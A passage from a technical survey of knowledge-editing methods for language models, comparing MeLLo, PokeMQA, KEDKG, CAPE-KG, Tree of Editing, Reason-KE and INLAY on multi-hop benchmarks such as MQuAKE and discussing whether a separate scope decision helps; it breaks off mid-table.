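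The counterfactual part, MQuAKE-CF, has 9,218 instances. Each replaces one to four facts in a chain with random alternatives of the right type. The temporal part, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 instances based on real changes, such as a new head of government. MQuAKE-T is easier because each instance has a single edit and about three quarters of the questions have only two hops.

Most experiments use 3,000 of the counterfactual instances. Zhong and colleagues replaced this subset in September 2024 because some of its edits contradicted each other, and their scores below are the corrected ones. Many later papers kept the old subset, so scores often can't be compared across papers.

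An instance counts as correct if the model answers any of the three phrasings correctly. With $Q$ for the phrasings, $f^*$ for the edited model and $a^*$ for the new answer, the score is

$$\mathbb{1}\Big[\bigvee_{q\in Q} f^*(q) = a^*\Big]$$

This is generous, because a model with an independent 30% chance of answering each of the three phrasings correctly would pass about 66% of instances. The actual effect is smaller because errors on the three phrasings tend to coincide.

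### How weight editors did in 2023

Zhong and colleagues first tested weight editors on GPT-J, applying the edits of one instance at a time:

| Method | New facts recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop questions, with reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (old answers) | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
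| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After editing with MEMIT, the model recalled nearly every new fact but correctly answered only 7% of the multi-hop questions. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, helped ROME the most, but mainly on short chains. With this prompting, ROME scored 37.3% on two-hop questions and 7.7% on four-hop ones. The gap between recall and multi-hop accuracy was even wider on MQuAKE-T, where the model edited with ROME recalled every edit but correctly answered 0.3% of the multi-hop questions without chain-of-thought prompting and 11.3% with it.

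*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) proposes an explanation based on the order of layers. To say where the world's tallest building is, a model has to identify the building in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up the location. ROME writes each fact into a single layer. If the model identifies the building only after that layer, it can't use a new location stored there. The paper's remedy is to insert copies of the same fact into several layers between the 5th and the 20th.

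A model that writes out its steps avoids part of this problem because it can read the intermediate answer back as text. With step-by-step reasoning, *EngramEdit*, which stores facts in an added memory, was nearly three times as accurate as the strongest competing editor on 3,000 MQuAKE cases. Weight changes can also support a text memory. In *TASK Memory*, adding a weight patch to the text notes raised multi-hop accuracy from 69.0% to 76.8% and cut the share of answers that reverted to the old fact from 6.5% to 3.0%.

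### MeLLo's loop

MeLLo turns each edit into a sentence and uses an off-the-shelf retriever, Contriever, to embed it. A prompt with four worked examples then guides the base model through a loop:

1. The model writes the next sub-question.
2. It gives a tentative answer from its own knowledge.
3. Contriever fetches the stored edit closest to the sub-question.
4. The model checks whether that edit contradicts the tentative answer. If it does, the model adopts the answer in the edit. If not, it keeps its own.
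5. The model writes another sub-question or gives the final answer.

With only the two WALL-E edits in memory, a successful run would look like this:

| Sub-question | Tentative answer | Retrieved edit | Contradiction? | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who created WALL-E? | Andrew Stanton | WALL-E was created by James Watt | Yes | James Watt |
| Who employed James Watt? | University of Glasgow | WALL-E was created by James Watt | No | University of Glasgow |
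| In which city is the University of Glasgow's headquarters? | Glasgow | The University of Glasgow's headquarters is in Beijing | Yes | Beijing |

The loop turns a hard in-scope question into several easy ones. By the third row, the sub-question is almost a rewording of the edit, so an ordinary retriever can match the two. Contriever has no threshold, so it returns an edit even when none applies. This creates a risk in the second row, where the model has to recognise that the edit about WALL-E is irrelevant to Watt's employer.

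MeLLo needs no training and no access to weights, and deleting a sentence from the memory removes an edit. But it relies on the base model to write the sub-questions, recall unedited facts and check for contradictions, and a mistake in any of these can make the later steps wrong.

### Accuracy as the memory fills

Zhong and colleagues stored the edits of up to 3,000 instances together, which comes to roughly 6,100 edits if repeats count separately. The MQuAKE-CF scores were:

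| Base model | Editor | 1 instance | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 11.8 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| GPT-J | MEND | 11.7 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-J | MeLLo | 38.9 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | MeLLo | 38.7 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | MeLLo | 52.1 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 30.9 |

MeLLo beat the weight editors at every number of edited instances, but its accuracy on GPT-J fell by nearly half when that number rose from 1 to 100. Retrieval accounts for part of the drop. On GPT-3.5, MeLLo retrieved every edit an instance needed 88.1% of the time with one instance in memory and 59.7% of the time with 3,000. The 88.1% is surprisingly low, since one instance has at most four edits. In many of these failures, the model probably never generated the sub-question that would have retrieved the missing edit.

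Retrieval can't account for all the errors. With 3,000 instances, MeLLo found all the needed edits for 59.7% of them but answered only 30.9% correctly, so it failed on at least 48% of the instances where retrieval was complete. (The paper also gives a success rate of 73.1% after complete retrieval, but that would put overall accuracy at 43.6% or more, so the figure probably predates the correction.)

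On MQuAKE-T, the loss of accuracy as the memory grew depended heavily on the base model. When the memory went from 1 instance to all 1,868, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 30.7%, while a GPT-3.5 model's fell only from 91.1% to 85.5%. Both used the same retriever and edits, so the most likely explanation is that GPT-J wrote worse sub-questions or accepted more of the irrelevant edits retrieved from a full memory.

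### PokeMQA: a separate check for each step

MeLLo's prompt uses four examples to teach the model both to split questions and to detect contradictions. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue in *PokeMQA* that these two tasks interfere with each other. Their system leaves the splitting to the model and replaces the contradiction check with a trained scope detector. The model answers a sub-question from an edit if the detector finds one that applies, and from its own knowledge otherwise.

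The detector uses both of SERAC's classifier designs in sequence. An embedding model quickly discards most edits, and a slower model then reads each remaining edit together with the sub-question. Both models are trained with the same kind of loss as SERAC's classifier, using other questions from the same batch as negative examples.

PokeMQA also defines scope more narrowly than Mitchell and colleagues, whose definition puts "Who is married to the British prime minister?" within the scope of the prime minister edit. Gu and colleagues count only direct questions about the edited fact, because the model should already have split up anything more complicated. The detector therefore only has to recognise rewordings, which is much easier, as SERAC's results on easy and hard in-scope questions showed.

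PokeMQA also helps the model with the first split, when it has no earlier answers to work from. It finds the main name in the question, looks it up in Wikidata and adds a short note, such as "Messi, a human".

Gu and colleagues also introduced a stricter score, hop-wise accuracy, which requires every intermediate answer to be correct. A model asked which continent Messi's club is in may name the wrong European club and still get the right answer, "Europe". On GPT-3.5, with one instance in memory, MeLLo gave the right final answer 57.4% of the time but got every step right only 28.8% of the time. PokeMQA scored 67.3% and 56.4%. The larger gain in hop-wise accuracy suggests that PokeMQA mainly made the reasoning more reliable.

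### Edits as a knowledge graph: KEDKG and CAPE-KG

When edits are stored as a list of sentences, a retriever can confuse sentences about different facts, and an outdated edit stays in the list next to its replacement. A knowledge graph instead stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, so a system can look up the subject and the relation separately.

*LLM-Based Multi-Hop Question Answering with Knowledge Graph Integration in Evolving Environments* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents GMeLLo, an early version of this idea. GMeLLo applies the edits to Wikidata and converts each question into a formal query. With the edits from 3,000 instances stored, it scored 49.0% with GPT-J, compared with 9.8% for MeLLo on the same older subset. Some of that gain has little to do with finding edits, because MQuAKE's chains come from Wikidata, so the graph also supplies the unedited facts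 that MeLLo has to get from GPT-J.

KEDKG, which Lu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Knowledge Editing with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, presented in 2025, keeps only the edits in its graph. It changes three parts of MeLLo's loop:

- **Splitting.** A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama model writes all the sub-questions at once and leaves a placeholder for each answer it doesn't know yet. For the WALL-E question, these would be "Who created WALL-E?", "Who employed [ENT]?" and "Where is the headquarters of [ENT]?"
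- **Retrieval.** One small classifier picks out the subject of each sub-question. If that subject is in the graph, another classifier scores its stored relations, and KEDKG uses the best one if its score exceeds 0.5. Otherwise the base model answers alone.
- **Replacement.** A new edit deletes any stored edit with the same subject and relation. When Keir Starmer replaces Rishi Sunak as prime minister, Sunak's entry disappears. This is right for a post with one holder, but with a relation such as "child", adding a second child would delete the first.

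KEDKG's two classifiers matter most to its accuracy. With one instance in memory, KEDKG on Llama 2 7B scored 66.8%. Accuracy dropped to 35.2% when Lu and colleagues replaced the subject classifier with a general sentence-similarity model, and to 20.0% when they replaced the relation classifier. Deleting old edits made almost no difference with one instance in memory but added 7.2 points with all 3,000, where the old subset's edits contradict one another.

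CAPE-KG is designed to address those contradictions. *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Deng, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one test case changes the origin of K-pop to Turkey and another changes it to Germany. KEDKG can keep only one of these edits, so it will use the wrong country for at least one of the two questions. CAPE-KG keeps a base graph of unedited facts and gives each test case its own overlay of edits. It looks up a sub-question in the overlay if the sub-question's subject or relation appears in that case's edits, and in the base graph otherwise. If it can't find a matching entry but the sub-question still seems to concern an edit, CAPE-KG puts the edit in the model's prompt, whereas KEDKG would let the model answer from memory.

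On Llama 2 7B and the older subset, the four editors compare as follows:

| Editor | 1 instance: final answer | 1 instance: every step | 3,000 instances: final answer | 3,000 instances: every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 33.6 | 9.9 | 17.3 | 9.9 |
| PokeMQA | 44.1 | 30.6 | 32.8 | 23.9 |
| KEDKG | 66.8 | 63.7 | 48.3 | 43.9 |
| CAPE-KG | 78.0 | 70.4 | 78.4 | 70.8 |

KEDKG's improvement over PokeMQA is largest on the stricter measure, as one would expect from a better split of the question and a more precise lookup. CAPE-KG's scores don't fall as the memory grows because Deng and colleagues assume that the system knows which case a question belongs to, so it searches only that case's few edits. That assumption would suit a service in which each customer has a separate set of corrections. But the scores show little about how well CAPE-KG would find the right edit in one large shared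 memory, as the other three editors had to.

In the single-instance setting, where the comparison is fairer, CAPE-KG still leads KEDKG by 11 points. Most of that lead probably comes from its retrieval steps. Disabling them cut accuracy from 79.8% to 53.3% at GPT-3.5's scale, while disabling the layered graph cut it only to 75.0%.

### Tree of Editing: several chains at once

All of these systems follow a single chain, so errors accumulate. If each step independently had a 90% chance of success, a four-step chain would succeed only 66% of the time. Guo, Sun and colleagues replace the chain with a tree in Tree of Editing, a 2026 system described in *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*.

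At each step the model writes up to three candidate sub-questions. The system answers each one, checks it against the memory and scores it for relevance and usefulness. It then extends only the two best candidates, to a maximum depth of five. When enough branches have produced an answer, the system picks the answer from the branch with the highest average score. A poor sub-question therefore spoils only its own branch, and the others can still reach the right answer.

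Tree of Editing also fixes the contradiction check. Guo and colleagues argue that language models are poor at judging their own answers because they favour information that agrees with what they learned in training. Tree of Editing instead uses a small natural language inference model, which estimates whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The system keeps the base model's answer only if "neutral" is the most probable label, and otherwise uses the retrieved edit.

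Their MQuAKE-CF results on Llama 3 8B make it possible to estimate what each change contributed:

| | Language model checks for contradictions | Inference model checks for contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 30.4 (MeLLo) | 42.0 |
| Tree | 38.1 | 53.1 |

The separate check added 12 to 15 points and the tree added 8 to 11. These contributions are approximate because MeLLo and Tree of Editing also use different prompts. The inference model judged 92.0% of cases correctly, compared with 78.5% for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o-mini reached 91.5% and nearly matched the inference model in the full system (51.8%), so self-checking may be a problem mainly for small models.

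A larger tree didn't improve the results further on this test. On one GPU, the default tree took two to three times as long as a single chain. Stronger base models helped all the editors but didn't solve the task. With GPT-4o, Tree of Editing scored 60.8% and MeLLo scored 45.3%. RAE, an editor that retrieves chains of facts from a knowledge graph, scored 58.7%.

### Reason-KE: one pass over supplied edits

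The loops above call a model many times for each question. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces Reason-KE, which puts the edits in the prompt and trains the model to answer in a single response. In that response, the model restates the edits, judges which ones are relevant, applies or ignores each, and then reasons to the final answer. Training changes the model's weights once, and later edits change only the prompt.

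The training data came from the 9,218 instances of MQuAKE-CF, for which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote worked solutions. Nine in ten examples contained only relevant edits, and the rest also contained two or four distractors, meaning edits that have no bearing on the question. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these solutions and tested it on 3,000 separate MQuAKE instances. For the tests, they chose distractors that resembled the relevant edits. The averages over two-, three- and four-hop questions were:

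| Method | No distractors | 2 distractors | 4 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 43.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| PokeMQA | 53.8 | 47.1 | 45.6 |
| RAE | 78.8 | 71.0 | 67.9 |
| Qwen trained to give only the answer | 92.0 | 50.6 | 38.4 |
| Reason-KE | 93.8 | 89.2 | 87.5 |

MeLLo and PokeMQA ran on the much larger DeepSeek-V3 because they worked poorly on Qwen.

When the prompt contained only relevant edits, the trained version of Qwen that answered immediately did almost as well as the one that reasoned first. With four distractors, it scored 49 points lower. The written reasoning therefore helped mainly with choosing between edits. Leaving the distractor examples out of training lowered Reason-KE's score by little more than a point, so most of this ability came from learning to judge relevance explicitly.

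In 1,852 of the 3,000 test instances, the final answer already appears as the new object of one of the edits, so a model could find it without following the chain. On these instances, Reason-KE's accuracy barely changed with four distractors (97.1% to 96.7%). Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that it doesn't depend on exposed answers, but a model that copied the object of the most relevant edit would be just as stable. The other 1,148 instances are a better test because the model has to work out the answer. The published scores imply that Reason-KE's accuracy on them fell from about 89% without distractors to 73% with four, a larger drop than in its overall score.

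Reason-KE's 90% average also can't be compared with the 30.9% that MeLLo reached on GPT-3.5 with 3,000 instances stored. Reason-KE's prompt always contained the edits it needed, including ones like the University of Glasgow edit that a search with the original question would miss. It had also trained on thousands of questions of the same type. The results show how well a small model can use the right edits when they are mixed with a few wrong ones, but not how a system would find the right edits in a large memory.

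### Reason-KE++: rewarding the steps as well as the answer

A model trained on worked solutions may copy their layout without learning to reason. *Reason-KE++* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that makes NASA the manufacturer of the Volkswagen Caddy. Asked where the Caddy's manufacturer has its headquarters, Reason-KE answered "Houston" instead of "Washington D.C." Reason-KE did apply the edit, although the paper presents the error as old knowledge overriding it. The mistake was about NASA's headquarters, which no edit had changed, so a perfect edit memory would not have prevented it.

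Reason-KE++ starts with 718 worked examples built from CounterFact and then uses reinforcement learning on MQuAKE-CF. An answer in the wrong format scores $-1$. Any other answer scores

$$R = \alpha R_{process} + (1-\alpha) R_{outcome}$$

where $R_{outcome}$ measures word overlap with the correct final answer and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The process score $R_{process}$ depends on whether the model wrote the right number of sub-questions, how closely they match the reference ones, and how many of their answers are correct.

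To see what each part of the reward did, Wu and colleagues added the parts one at a time:

| Training | Final answer | Valid format | Right number of steps | Step answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 81.9 | 84.9 | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| Plus reward for the final answer | 94.7 | 73.5 | 19.0 | 16.3 |
| Plus reward for format | 95.6 | 99.8 | 39.8 | 29.7 |
| Plus reward for number of steps | 95.4 | 100.0 | 90.2 | 78.2 |
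| Full Reason-KE++ | 95.5 | 100.0 | 94.9 | 87.2 |

Rewarding only the final answer raised accuracy by 13 points, but the model still wrote the right number of steps in just 19% of cases. The number of correct steps was already low after the worked examples and hardly changed under this reward, which gave no credit for correct steps. Wu and colleagues say the reward made the reasoning collapse, but their figures show a milder effect.

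A low step score doesn't always mean bad reasoning, because merging two hops into one correct step also lowers the score. The full reward improved final accuracy by less than a point over the final-answer reward alone. Its benefit is more accurate written steps, which help an engineer trace which edit led to an answer. A chain whose steps are right 87% of the time is much more useful for this than one whose steps are right 16% of the time.

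Reason-KE++ also handled distractors better, averaging 98.4% without them and 93.4% with four. The published scores imply about 97% and 85% on the instances where no edit contains the final answer.

### Instruction-based chain-of-thought editing

*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) extended one-pass reasoning to edits written as ordinary text, such as news articles. Its system, CoT2Edit, also adds a retriever, so it doesn't need to be given the right edits.

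The training data consists of 2,000 MQuAKE instances, about 1,000 passages of unstructured text and roughly 10,000 synthetic examples. Language models wrote the reasoning, and the researchers discarded examples whose final answers didn't match a reference. The model first learns from worked solutions and then trains with GRPO, which MO-IKE also uses to learn its prompts. High-scoring answers from each round become part of the training data for the next.

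On Llama 3 8B, CoT2Edit scored 93.6% on CounterFact's edited facts. It scored 86.8% without the worked solutions, 91.0% without GRPO, and 55.1% with no training. On WikiUpdate, where the edits are passages, it scored 85.9%, while ROME, MEMIT and the other weight editors tested scored zero. On MQuAKE it scored 92.0% on a measure that Fu and colleagues treat as a test of multi-hop inference, compared with 78.7% for the next-best method. MQuAKE also supplied part of the training data, so this isn't a test on unfamiliar material.

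CoT2Edit's reward covers only the final answer and the format. In the Reason-KE++ experiments, a reward of this kind produced accurate final answers but left 70% of the intermediate answers wrong or missing. A high score for CoT2Edit therefore doesn't guarantee that its written reasoning is sound.

CoT2Edit retrieves an edit for every question and relies on the model to ignore it when it is irrelevant. Even a model trained to do this often failed. On zsRE, whose locality questions are unrelated to the edits, locality was 73.1% with Llama 3 8B and 85.6% with Qwen3-14B. The retriever also searches with the original question and returns the closest edit. For the WALL-E question, that would probably be the edit about James Watt. The model could then infer the University of Glasgow, but without another search it would place the headquarters in Glasgow.

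## Is a separate scope decision needed, and can tests measure it?

SERAC and the systems that follow it are built on the assumption that a dedicated component must decide, for every question, whether a stored edit applies. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes VICE, an editor for models that handle both images and text. VICE keeps this design by first retrieving a stored edit and then running a separate trained check on whether to use it.

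In August 2026 Singh questioned the evidence behind this design, arguing that common tests can't reward a good scope decision because the right decision on every question is to apply the edit. If so, a high score on those tests is almost no evidence that a system's classifier works well.

### INLAY: a table of edits beside a frozen model

To test this, Singh built INLAY, a system that can carry out every possible decision on the same question. It leaves the base model frozen and keeps the edits in a table. Each row holds the tokens of the new answer and an embedding of the edit's question from a separate sentence encoder. Adding a row takes 5 to 15 milliseconds, and deleting the row removes the edit completely.

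A gate then checks the row closest to a new question:

- The question must be similar enough to the stored one.
- The row must beat the runner-up by a set margin.
- The question must concern the stored relation, not just the stored subject.

If the row passes, INLAY makes the model recite the stored answer. Write $z_v$ for the model's score for token $v$ and $y_k$ for the $k$-th token of the stored answer. At step $k$, INLAY adds a bias $b$ to that token's score alone:

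$$z'_v = z_v + b\cdot \mathbb{1}\{v = y_k\}$$

The bias is large enough to rank $y_k$ first, so the prime minister edit produces "Rishi" and then "Sunak". If the gate rejects the row, the output is identical to the base model's. Recitation can't combine an edit with other facts, so the experiments also include a second method, in which the model reasons over the retrieved evidence.

### A gate that is confident when it is wrong

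Singh first tried to improve the gate. On MQuAKE-CF, gating lowered accuracy by up to 15.87 points. Recalibrating the verifier, the model that scores how well an edit fits a question, lowered the rate of false matches only from 18.33% to 18.22%. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions because the wrong matches already scored above 0.97.

Singh calls such a score saturated. If a verifier gives the best candidate 0.99 and four unrelated ones 0.98, the high top score is no sign that it has found the right edit. The gap between candidates is more informative, so Singh trained a small model on features such as the margin over the next candidate and the number of candidates above the threshold. On MQuAKE-CF, which wasn't in its training data, the model separated reliable from unreliable retrievals with an AUROC of 0.956 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Using it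 to adjust the gate raised accuracy by 15.9 points on two of the three versions of MQuAKE-CF.

This looked like a success for better scope decisions, until Singh measured how much any such decision could gain.

### Every action on 1,689 queries

The queries came from CounterFact, WikiUpdate and MQuAKE-CF. Each dataset supplied its edits as clean facts, as passages of prose, and as facts extracted from text. For every query, Singh ran and scored three actions: reciting the stored answer, reasoning over the retrieved evidence, and abstaining, which leaves the model to answer from its own knowledge.

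The results give the score of a perfect router, one that always picks an action that works if there is one. Singh compared it with a one-line rule that recites the stored answer where possible and otherwise reasons over the evidence. The two tied in all nine combinations of dataset and form, so one figure serves for both:

| Dataset | Queries per form | Clean facts | Prose | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
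| CounterFact | 250 | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.840 |
| WikiUpdate | 250 | 0.996 | 0.428 | 0.480 |
| MQuAKE-CF | 63 | 1.000 | 0.810 | 0.857 |

Over all 1,689 queries, both scored 0.7874. Abstaining gave the right answer on 19 queries, and on each of them another action did too. The trained model's 15.9-point gain therefore came from undoing the harm done by the fixed gate, which the one-line rule avoids without training.

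The scores also imply that no action worked on about 359 queries, or 21%. On WikiUpdate's prose passages, every action failed more than half the time. Better retrieval or reading of the evidence might help with those queries, but choosing better among the three actions couldn't.

### Why abstaining never won

In the experiment, the expected answer to every query was the one after the edit. If the expected answer to "Who is Britain's prime minister?" is "Rishi Sunak", a model that ignores the edit and outputs "Boris Johnson" is marked wrong. Ignoring the edit would have been right for the question about 1942, but the experiment had no questions of that kind.

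A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a share $p$ of a test's questions is in scope, and a system that always applies the closest edit leaves a fraction $L$ of out-of-scope answers unchanged. A perfect scope decision would leave them all unchanged, without affecting the in-scope answers. It would therefore improve the overall score by

$$G = (1-p)(1-L)$$

When $p = 1$, the gain is zero, however much damage the system would do to other questions.

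Singh tested the explanation by removing the matching edit from memory for a random half of the queries. With the prime minister edit gone, for example, the closest remaining edit might be the one about Charles III, and the system should reject it and answer "Boris Johnson". The perfect router's lead over the one-line rule rose from 0 to 0.0420, or about 71 queries. Nearly all of the lead came from the half with missing edits, where it was 0.0785, and it was 0.0025 in the other half.

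The follow-up supports the explanation but is a poor measure of how much a scope decision helps. Rejecting the retrieved edit was right for roughly 845 queries, but abstaining was the only action that worked for 52 of them. On the others, the model may not have known the original answer, or it may have ignored the irrelevant evidence without a gate. Singh also warns that a deleted row is only a stand-in for a real out-of-scope question. The follow-up still lacks the hardest cases, such as the 1942 question with the prime minister edit still in memory.

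### How far the result reaches

Singh applies the conclusion too broadly, to all the benchmarks used for SERAC-like systems. The tasks that Mitchell and colleagues built for SERAC include hard out-of-scope inputs, and SERAC's second model gets nearly all of those in QA-hard wrong if the classifier passes them to it.

CounterFact also contains negatives, called neighbourhood prompts, for which the system should reject the edit. The routing experiment left them out, but Singh's appendix reports the percentage of answers to them that stayed unchanged. A system that rejected the edit on all of these prompts would score 100%. With GPT-J, INLAY scored 82.6%, while RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), which puts the retrieved text in the prompt for the model to answer from, scored 46.1%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were similar, at 82.3% and 41.2%.

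CounterFact's combined score, a harmonic mean, increases with that improvement. RAG scored 0.546 on GPT-J. It would have scored 0.694 if it had rejected every edit on the neighbourhood prompts and done no worse on the rest.

The same figures suggest that a scope decision could help far more than the follow-up's result suggests. With $L = 0.461$ and half the questions out of scope, the formula gives a gain of 0.27, more than six times the 0.0420 that Singh measured. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since the neighbourhood score counts changed answers and the follow-up counts wrong ones. But a gap this large suggests the value of a scope decision depends heavily on which negatives a test includes.

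Singh's audit of INLAY found a different weakness in common tests. In the main CounterFact and zsRE runs, the memory held only one edit at a time, so the margin check had no runner-up to compare with the best match. In a separate run with 400 edits to GPT-2 XL, raising the required margin from 0 to 0.15 increased locality from 57% to 100%. A test with many negatives can therefore still miss most of the difficulty if the memory is nearly empty.

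The relation check was less successful. In an isolated test, it cut INLAY's rate of wrongly applying edits from 97% to 67%. A bug had disabled the check in the published RippleEdits runs, and fixing it changed the overall scores by at most 0.003. Singh does accept RippleEdits' questions about the edited subject's other facts as partial negatives.

In Singh's multi-hop runs, INLAY also did much better once it could answer unedited steps from the model's own knowledge. The routing experiment's result therefore holds for the questions it used and for any test where every answer is an edited fact. It doesn't show that a scope decision is useless, or that no editing test measures it.

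### The case for scoring unedited questions

The original MQuAKE experiments fit Singh's description better than CounterFact does, because they scored only cases with an edit. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, argue that scoring only these cases can make an editor seem more reliable than it is. Most facts never need editing, so a system that handles edits well but gets ordinary questions wrong would be nearly useless. They found that existing editors often fail by retrieving an unrelated edit for a question that needs none.

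One test question asks for the capital of the country where *Premam*, an Indian film, originated. The model correctly answered "India" to the first sub-question. MeLLo then retrieved an edit saying that Carnatic music was created in Poland and treated it as a correction, so the next sub-question was about the capital of Poland.

Zhong, Lu and colleagues' system, GWalk, avoided this mistake by storing edits as a graph. It searches for the subject first and then for the relation, using a similarity threshold. The graph held no matching edit for *Premam*. GWalk has no trained scope classifier, but its lookup can return nothing, which amounts to a scope decision.

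The cases left out of the original MQuAKE experiments can't simply be scored as unedited questions, because edits from other cases change some of their answers. One case changes the citizenship of the actor Kamal Haasan from India to the United States. Another, supposedly unedited, asks which continent his country is in and expects "Asia". A system that correctly used the edit would answer "North America" and be marked wrong. With only 100 cases edited, such conflicts affected 67% of the 3,000 cases.

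*MQuAKE-Remastered* hides the conflicting edits while it scores each case. On Llama-3.1-8B with 100 cases edited, this correction raised GWalk's accuracy on unedited questions from 45.7% to 72.4% without any change to GWalk.

On the corrected 3,000-case dataset, the two systems scored as follows with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Cases edited | MeLLo: edited | MeLLo: unedited | GWalk: edited | GWalk: unedited |
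|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.0 | 40.2 | 65.0 | 65.3 |
| 1,000 | 23.9 | 40.9 | 68.4 | 63.4 |

GWalk's lead on unedited questions can't all be due to rejecting irrelevant edits, because GWalk also splits questions differently. A run with an empty memory would show how many of the errors come from the edits.

### Newer tests with genuine negatives

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 include out-of-scope questions, which a model should answer without using the edit. In *UniEdit*, Chen and colleagues pair each edit with one such question. Some of these questions share the edit's subject, relation or object, and others start from a random entity.

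Jung and colleagues tested their system, LightEdit, on UniEdit without training its classifier on that dataset. Its locality was 92.4%, compared with 84.3% for SERAC and 80.8% for IKE. GRACE's locality was almost 100%, but its generalisation score was 51.9%, practically the same as the unedited model's 51.8%. A system that hardly ever applies its edits scores very high on locality, so questions that should not trigger an edit are informative only alongside questions that require it.

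LightEdit's classifier was right on every zsRE pair it was tested on, but on only 83% of CounterFact pairs. zsRE's negatives are evidently too easy to distinguish one good classifier from another. Some systems fail even on easy negatives. When asked who created the ASP.NET MVC software framework, LightEdit answered "Microsoft", but the earlier editor RECIPE answered "Netherlands" because its retriever had returned an edit about the headquarters of the charity WaterAid.

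Zhong, Lu and colleagues also suggest testing edited systems on ordinary benchmarks unrelated to the edits. Jung and colleagues did something close to this with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Llama scored 51.8% both before editing and with LightEdit, but only 4.6% with LTE, which fine-tunes the model to use retrieved edits. The fine-tuning may have caused much of that drop, so the result isn't a clean measure of LTE's scope decisions.

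*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced FINE-KED, which covers the kind of negative that CounterFact lacks. Its questions keep the edited subject but change the relation, and are graded by how similar the two relations are. Editing with ROME reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the hardest questions from 81.3% to 47.8%. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) also scores other facts about the edited subject, and found that a single edit can seriously damage them.

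*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests edited models with negated prompts instead. For example, after an edit that changes the British prime minister to Sunak, a model shouldn't complete "The British prime minister is not" with "Sunak". The paper concludes that much of the apparent success of weight editors comes from shortcuts.

The FINE-KED and negation experiments tested only weight editors. Running SERAC, WISE or INLAY on the same questions would show whether their gates respond to a question's meaning or mainly to the words it shares with an edit.

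### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would use one shared memory with thousands of edits, including several about the same subject. It would then ask questions at different distances from each edit. For the prime minister edit, they might include:

| Kind of question | Example | Should the edit apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Who leads the British government? | Yes |
| Consequence | Who is married to the British prime minister? | Yes |
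| Same relation, different subject | Who is Canada's head of government? | No |
| Same subject, different relation | What is the capital of the United Kingdom? | No |
| Same office, different date | Who was British prime minister in 1942? | No |
| Unrelated | What continent is Mount Whillans on? | No |

People would need to check the labels carefully. One of SERAC's fact-checking examples concerns the AFC, a conference of American football teams. The stored evidence is that only 7 of its 16 teams reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018. Mitchell and colleagues label the claim that fewer than half did so between 1995 and 2017 as out of scope. But the evidence settles this claim, because no more than 7 teams could have reached the Super Bowl in the shorter period. A classifier that correctly marked the claim as in scope would therefore be scored as wrong.

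The comparison should give one base model the same retrieved edits under four conditions:

- The model receives the closest edit with every question.
- The model also receives an instruction, with examples, to ignore edits that don't apply.
- A trained classifier removes edits before the model sees them.
- The test's own labels determine which edits the model sees.

Comparing the always-supplied edits with the label-based selection would show how much a perfect scope decision improves results. Comparing the instructed model with the trained classifier would show whether the decision needs a separate component. Jung and colleagues measured a large drop in performance when they removed their classifier, but that doesn't show how well a stronger model could make the decision from instructions. Recent tests of prompt-based editing suggest that small models still make it poorly.

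The results should also cover different proportions of in-scope questions, because the best policy can depend on that proportion. On GPT-J, Singh's RAG system applied 85.5% of CounterFact's edits successfully but left only 46.1% of neighbouring answers unchanged. If all out-of-scope questions were like those neighbourhood prompts, a system that never used an edit would outperform RAG whenever fewer than about 39% of questions were in scope.

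## Do stored edits carry through chains of facts?

An edit carries through a chain when a system uses it as one step in answering a question such as "Who is married to the British prime minister?" Stored edits now carry through much more often than they did in 2023, but still not reliably. With the edits from 3,000 MQuAKE cases in memory, GWalk, the graph-based system, scores at best 71.5% on a version of the dataset with its errors corrected. On the uncorrected version, it scores about 40% with the same base model. Low scores on MQuAKE therefore reflect both system failures and errors in the dataset.

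### Four ways for a chain to fail

The table gives an example of each kind of failure. The first two come from *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), and the third comes from Zhong, Lu and colleagues. The last example is made up, but INLAY failed in this way.

| Failure | Question | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
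| Wrong split | What is the capital of the country where *American Ninja Warrior* originated? | An edit makes Angri the capital of the United Kingdom. The model asks whether Angri is the correct capital instead of taking the next step. |
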